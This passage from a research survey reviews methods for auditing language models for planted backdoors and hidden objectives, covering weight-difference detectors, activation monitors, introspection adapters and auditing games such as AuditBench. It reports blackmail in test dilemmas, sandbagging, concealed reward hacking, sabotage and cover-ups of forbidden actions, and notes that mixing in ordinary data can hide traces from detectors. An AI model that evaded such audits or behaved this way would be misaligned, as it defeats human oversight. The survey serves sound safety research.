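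Training almost eliminated one form of misconduct but left others, which is evidence against a single basis for all of it. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas also changed what the model did in its own, which is evidence against an entirely separate basis for each situation. The effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, carried over in a similar way. Combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, these documents reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the effect of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

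Work on emergent misalignment also suggests a partly shared basis. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how narrow training shifted a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated ones, and found moderate to high overlap. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further between domains on tasks that a model had already learned well. This may be because a model handles such tasks with the same computations in every domain.

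Honesty seems to be partly separate from other aligned behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adding an honesty direction to the activations then raised the honesty score to as much as 79.4 per cent, but at least 20.8 per cent of the model's answers to the other questions were still misaligned.

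Kutasov and colleagues measured their models' behaviour but did not trace the effects of training to particular weights. Their different kinds of training worked better in combination, which could mean that each changed a different basis for the behaviour or that all changed the same one further. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Some of its good conduct apparently depended on the name in the prompt, so a test of the weights for that conduct would have to specify the name.

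## Blind tests of whether a hidden behaviour can be found from the weights

The researchers in these experiments knew which behaviour they were looking for, but an auditor who receives a new model usually doesn't. To find out how well an auditor could do, researchers run blind tests, in which one team trains a behaviour into a model and another team, or a program, tries to identify it. Because the first team knows the behaviour, it can check the answer, which nobody can do for a model whose hidden behaviours are unknown.

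A correct answer shows that a method can locate that kind of behaviour in that kind of model, but not that the model has no other hidden behaviours. The result may not carry over to behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training, since deliberate training could make a behaviour easier to find. The tests also need models with no planted behaviour, because a method that flagged every model would never miss a planted one.

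Many planted behaviours are backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Testing a model's outputs will normally miss a backdoor unless a test happens to include the trigger. The main reason to look for backdoors in the weights is that the weights that produce the behaviour are present whatever the input.

### Predictions from statistics of the weights

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) covers 120,000 convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images, trained on four datasets. Predictors ranked the networks by accuracy using only simple statistics of their weights, without running the networks. The R<sup>2</sup> was above 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The predictors could also rank networks trained on a dataset absent from the predictors' own training.

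Accuracy is much easier to predict from a network's weights than a hidden behaviour is, because a backdoored network can be as accurate on ordinary inputs as a clean one. Even a good predictor of accuracy is not a weight-level correlate of it. Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network changes many statistics of its weights without changing its accuracy, so someone could probably fool a predictor that relies on those statistics.

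*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses statistics of this kind to look for backdoors in language models. A LoRA adapter is a small set of low-rank changes that a user can add to a model's weights. A detector based on the shape of these changes perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones in held-out tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The paper leaves for future work both attackers who know about the detector and adapters that differ more from those in the tests.

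### A one-page summary of a weight change

A detector that gives only a verdict doesn't tell an auditor what the model does. This matters because customers often ask for changes that would look suspicious to an outsider, such as moving all their code to a new web address. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, therefore tried to get a description of the change in words:

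1. Subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Find the main directions in which this difference alters the activations, and list the tokens whose scores those directions affect most.
3. Take single tokens that occur in the answers to six sample tasks, feed each to the last block of neurons in both models, and list the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raises most.
4. Note how often the same changes occur in clean fine-tuned versions.
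5. Give the resulting page to a language model, together with a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and ask whether it did anything else that matters for security.

Bulut tested whether a hidden behaviour could be found from the weights, using versions of Gemma 3 270M, a model with 270 million weights, fine-tuned to write code. When the prompt contained a trigger phrase, the backdoored versions wrote code that sent web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The page for one backdoored version had a row showing that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean versions did this.

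| Fine-tuned version | What the reviewing model read | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| backdoored | weight summary | 40 of 47 |
| clean | weight summary | 7 of 320 |
| backdoored | weight summary without the rows that show the backdoor | 0 of 47 |
| backdoored | weight summary, with a brief that allowed the new address | 1 of 47 |
| backdoored | comparison of outputs on the six tasks | 46 of 47 |
| backdoored LoRA adapter | weight summary | 0 of 48 |
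| backdoored LoRA adapter | comparison of outputs | 41 of 48 |

The reviewing model correctly described the change in all 40 cases it caught. The third and fourth rows show that its verdicts depended on the evidence and the brief. This is a good example of locating a behaviour in the weights and stating it concisely.

But comparing outputs worked at least as well as examining the weights, and it needed only twelve forward passes and no knowledge of the trigger. It did far better for LoRA adapters, though its advantage for full fine-tuning could be chance. A short script with fixed rules also did about as well as the language model when using the weight summary.

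Detection depended heavily on the type of backdoor. The reviewing model detected 14 of 16 versions that redirected requests to an address with a different ending, ".localhost", and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address. It detected 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of the 12 that changed one character of the address. Bulut had designed the summary while studying the ".invalid" backdoor, so the method may have been tuned to it.

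Backdoors may be rare, so even with a false-alarm rate of 2.2 per cent, most flagged models could be clean. If one fine-tuned model in 1,000 had this backdoor, only about one flagged model in 27 would have it. In a small repeat with Gemma 3 1B, the reviewing model flagged all nine backdoored versions and none of 27 clean ones, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent.

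A backdoor is much easier to find by comparing the model with a clean version, but an auditor rarely has one. In an earlier test, Bulut gave a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. When shown 17 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, the language model identified the backdoored one every time. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

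### Watching for new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to decide what to monitor while a model runs. They apply singular value decomposition, which writes the difference as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^\top + \dots$$

The sizes $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are ordered from largest to smallest, so $u_1$ is the direction in which fine-tuning most changed what the table can add to the activations. Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20 directions from each of two tables per layer. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations on ordinary conversations, then flag any later input whose similarity falls outside this range.

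Suppose one direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its similarity with ordinary activations has always been between −0.2 and 0.3. If a prompt produces the activations (1, 1), their similarity with the direction is (0.6 + 0.8)/√2, or about 0.99, so the monitor flags the prompt.

The method's false-alarm rate also has an upper limit. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that input number $n$ sets a new record high for a given direction is about $1/n$, and so is the chance of a record low. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs.

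Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They also tested models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove some knowledge or ability. For the unlearned models, the monitor had to flag questions about the removed topic.

| What the fine-tuning did | Cases caught | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| backdoor, low-rank changes | 66.7–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
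| backdoor, all weights trained | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| backdoor, planted through reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| unlearning of harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The 66.7 per cent came from a model whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Ordinary users often type these, so the words had probably already widened the normal range. The method did much better with other trigger words.

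These detection rates are excellent, but an auditor could not have achieved them before release. Although the directions to monitor come from the weights, the method raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan say they cannot find a backdoor if no conversation in their sample contains its trigger.

The researchers also looked for behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 2.3 per cent of the directions had to do with emoji, compared with 0.2 per cent or less in OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of its replies, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The method can therefore find a behaviour that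 nobody planted, although people could have noticed this one by chatting with Qwen.

### Models that describe their own changes

One can train a model to answer questions about a weight difference instead of analysing the difference from outside. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model. Each brought up its own secret topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. Goel and colleagues then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these versions. A version with the adapter added was supposed to name its topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?", even without the code.

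A language model graded the answers for the other 100 versions from 1 to 5. With the adapter, answers from versions of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for the same question without it. Guesses based on the replies to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, the average with the adapter was 4.66. The adapter also worked to some extent when the fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

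It failed on an unfamiliar kind of training. Goel and colleagues trained a second set of versions on news stories, and a second adapter to name the headline behind each one.

| Adapter for Qwen3-4B | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

The method also failed to recover the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the three-digit code instead of the topic and tested them on 100 versions of each of five models. The adapters never gave the right code. An auditor could try all 1,000 codes, but this wouldn't work for a long phrase. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. They compare it to a program that scrambles its input and prints "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Anyone reading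 the program can see that it might print "yes", but working out which input makes it do so can be practically impossible. It may therefore be possible to find a correlate for "shows this behaviour on some input" without being able to list the inputs that cause it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even finding such a correlate can be infeasible if a trainer uses cryptography to hide a backdoor.

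In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues made the approach generalise much better by using larger models, more varied examples and a further round of training that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. They trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on hundreds of fine-tuned versions with planted behaviours, then tested it on nine models that answered encoded harmful requests, a behaviour unlike any in the adapter's training. With the adapter, five guesses summarised from a model's answers included the right behaviour 57.8 per cent of the time, though the models never mentioned the encoding.

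The adapters also produce many false alarms. They tend to make a model claim some of the behaviours used in training even when it has none of them. The problem is especially bad in the original model, where an auditor would most like to look for behaviours that arose naturally. To simulate such behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on top of a model that already had a hidden trait. The model then described the trait in 8 to 10 per cent of its answers, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when the trait was added after the adapter was trained.

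It is also uncertain whether these adapters read weights at all, because the model has to run to answer. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter works mainly on the weight changes or on the activations those changes produce.

### Traces that disappear when the data are diluted

The best evidence that planted behaviours are unusually easy to find comes from activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this average into tokens, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

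For a model trained on false baking facts, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added this difference to the activations and asked for a joke, the model wrote about baking methods instead.

Minder and colleagues gave this material to an AI agent and asked it what the model had been trained for. Other agents had to answer the same question by chatting with the two models.

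| What the agent had | Found the broad purpose | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| no activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This result clearly favours access to internals. But Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. Every training text was about the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by favouring that subject even on unrelated text. When they removed this bias, the models got worse at predicting the training texts, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary texts.

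They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data for several of the false-fact models. One ordinary text for every ten about the false facts was enough to weaken the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade reached even the level for naming the broad subject. The models still learned the false facts, though less firmly, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Anyone who wanted to hide a behaviour from this method could mix in ordinary text too. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot also left little or no trace.

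This weakens the case for every method tested on narrow fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan's directions come from the weight changes, which Minder and colleagues did not examine, so diluting the data might affect those directions less. The same could be true of Goel and colleagues' adapter, but only if it uses the weight changes and not the activations. Until someone tests these methods with diluted data, good results on narrowly trained models are weak evidence about behaviours that emerge from ordinary training.

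### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the auditors can combine whatever tools they have. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model (the program that grades a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective. Goel and colleagues point out that the teams were not allowed to use the model from before this training, so they could not compute a weight difference. One technique from the game doesn't require access to the model's internals. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which can bring out things it learned not to say as the assistant.

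In another auditing game the same year, a team at the UK AI Security Institute trained models to sandbag, meaning to do worse on tests than they could. Ten detection methods, some of them based on activations, failed to identify these models reliably. Shenoy and colleagues later tried an introspection adapter on two of the models, which described some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for comparable models that did not sandbag.

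Human teams can't take the same test twice, so in *AuditBench* Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to programming problems. For each behaviour they made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run.

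With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools didn't look inside the model. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers:

- 58.0 per cent of runs succeeded when the tool had the model continue raw text with no chat format,
- 53.2 per cent when it had the model write the user's messages,
- 51.6 per cent when it forced the model to begin its answer with chosen words.

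The tools that used internals read or altered activations, and their value depended on how the behaviour had got there.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confessing | Success with chat alone | Change with tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| documents describing it | good answers only | 40.2% | up 6.7 points |
| conversations showing it | good answers only | 33.5% | up 0.9 points |
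| documents describing it | good answers and confessions to avoid | – | down 3.5 points |
| conversations showing it | good answers and confessions to avoid | – | down 3.8 points |

When tools that used the model's internals succeeded, other tools usually did too. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. A sparse autoencoder, which lists the concepts present in the activations, raised this to 8 runs, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise, and none of the tools that used internals helped the agent to notice. When a different tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The tool was in effect searching the training data through the model's outputs. The agent followed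 up this clue and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use helpful evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found concepts related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better agent might get more out of the same tools, so the scores don't measure how much information the activations contain. The scores also don't include a false-alarm rate, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour.

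Shenoy and colleagues report that the same kind of agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with an introspection adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, report 58.0 per cent for continuing raw text, which would make the adapter's lead negligible. On a replica of the model from Marks's game, the model's output revealed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. The output never included the objective behind those behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

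In January 2026 Anthropic also published a test of its own audits, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The models had learned to sabotage the company openly, which should be easier to catch than sabotage a model tries to hide.

### What interpretability researchers expect

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. A month later Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had reverse-engineered the modular-addition network, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He still thought it worth having as one safeguard among several.

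By December that year, Nanda's team had largely given up on reverse engineering whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they now prefer to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and to measure progress by experiment. The first example in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect that it was being tested.

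Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but over the past year has turned to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey mainly cites urgency, because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. The change moves effort away from the complete account of a network that reading the weights directly would require. It is not an admission that interpretability has failed, and Anthropic says its techniques already make unsafe behaviour easier to detect.

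Some researchers at Anthropic still pursue that account. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program. They warn that good labels for its parts would not be enough, because superposition can create strong connections that serve no purpose. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused over millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues are trying to recognise such connections in a one-layer transformer.

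A system card describes a developer's safety tests of a new model. Lindsey cites the 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings are about what the models write and don't rely on reading the weights. Lindsey concludes that developers urgently need monitors that look inside a model, but these monitors read activations rather than weights.
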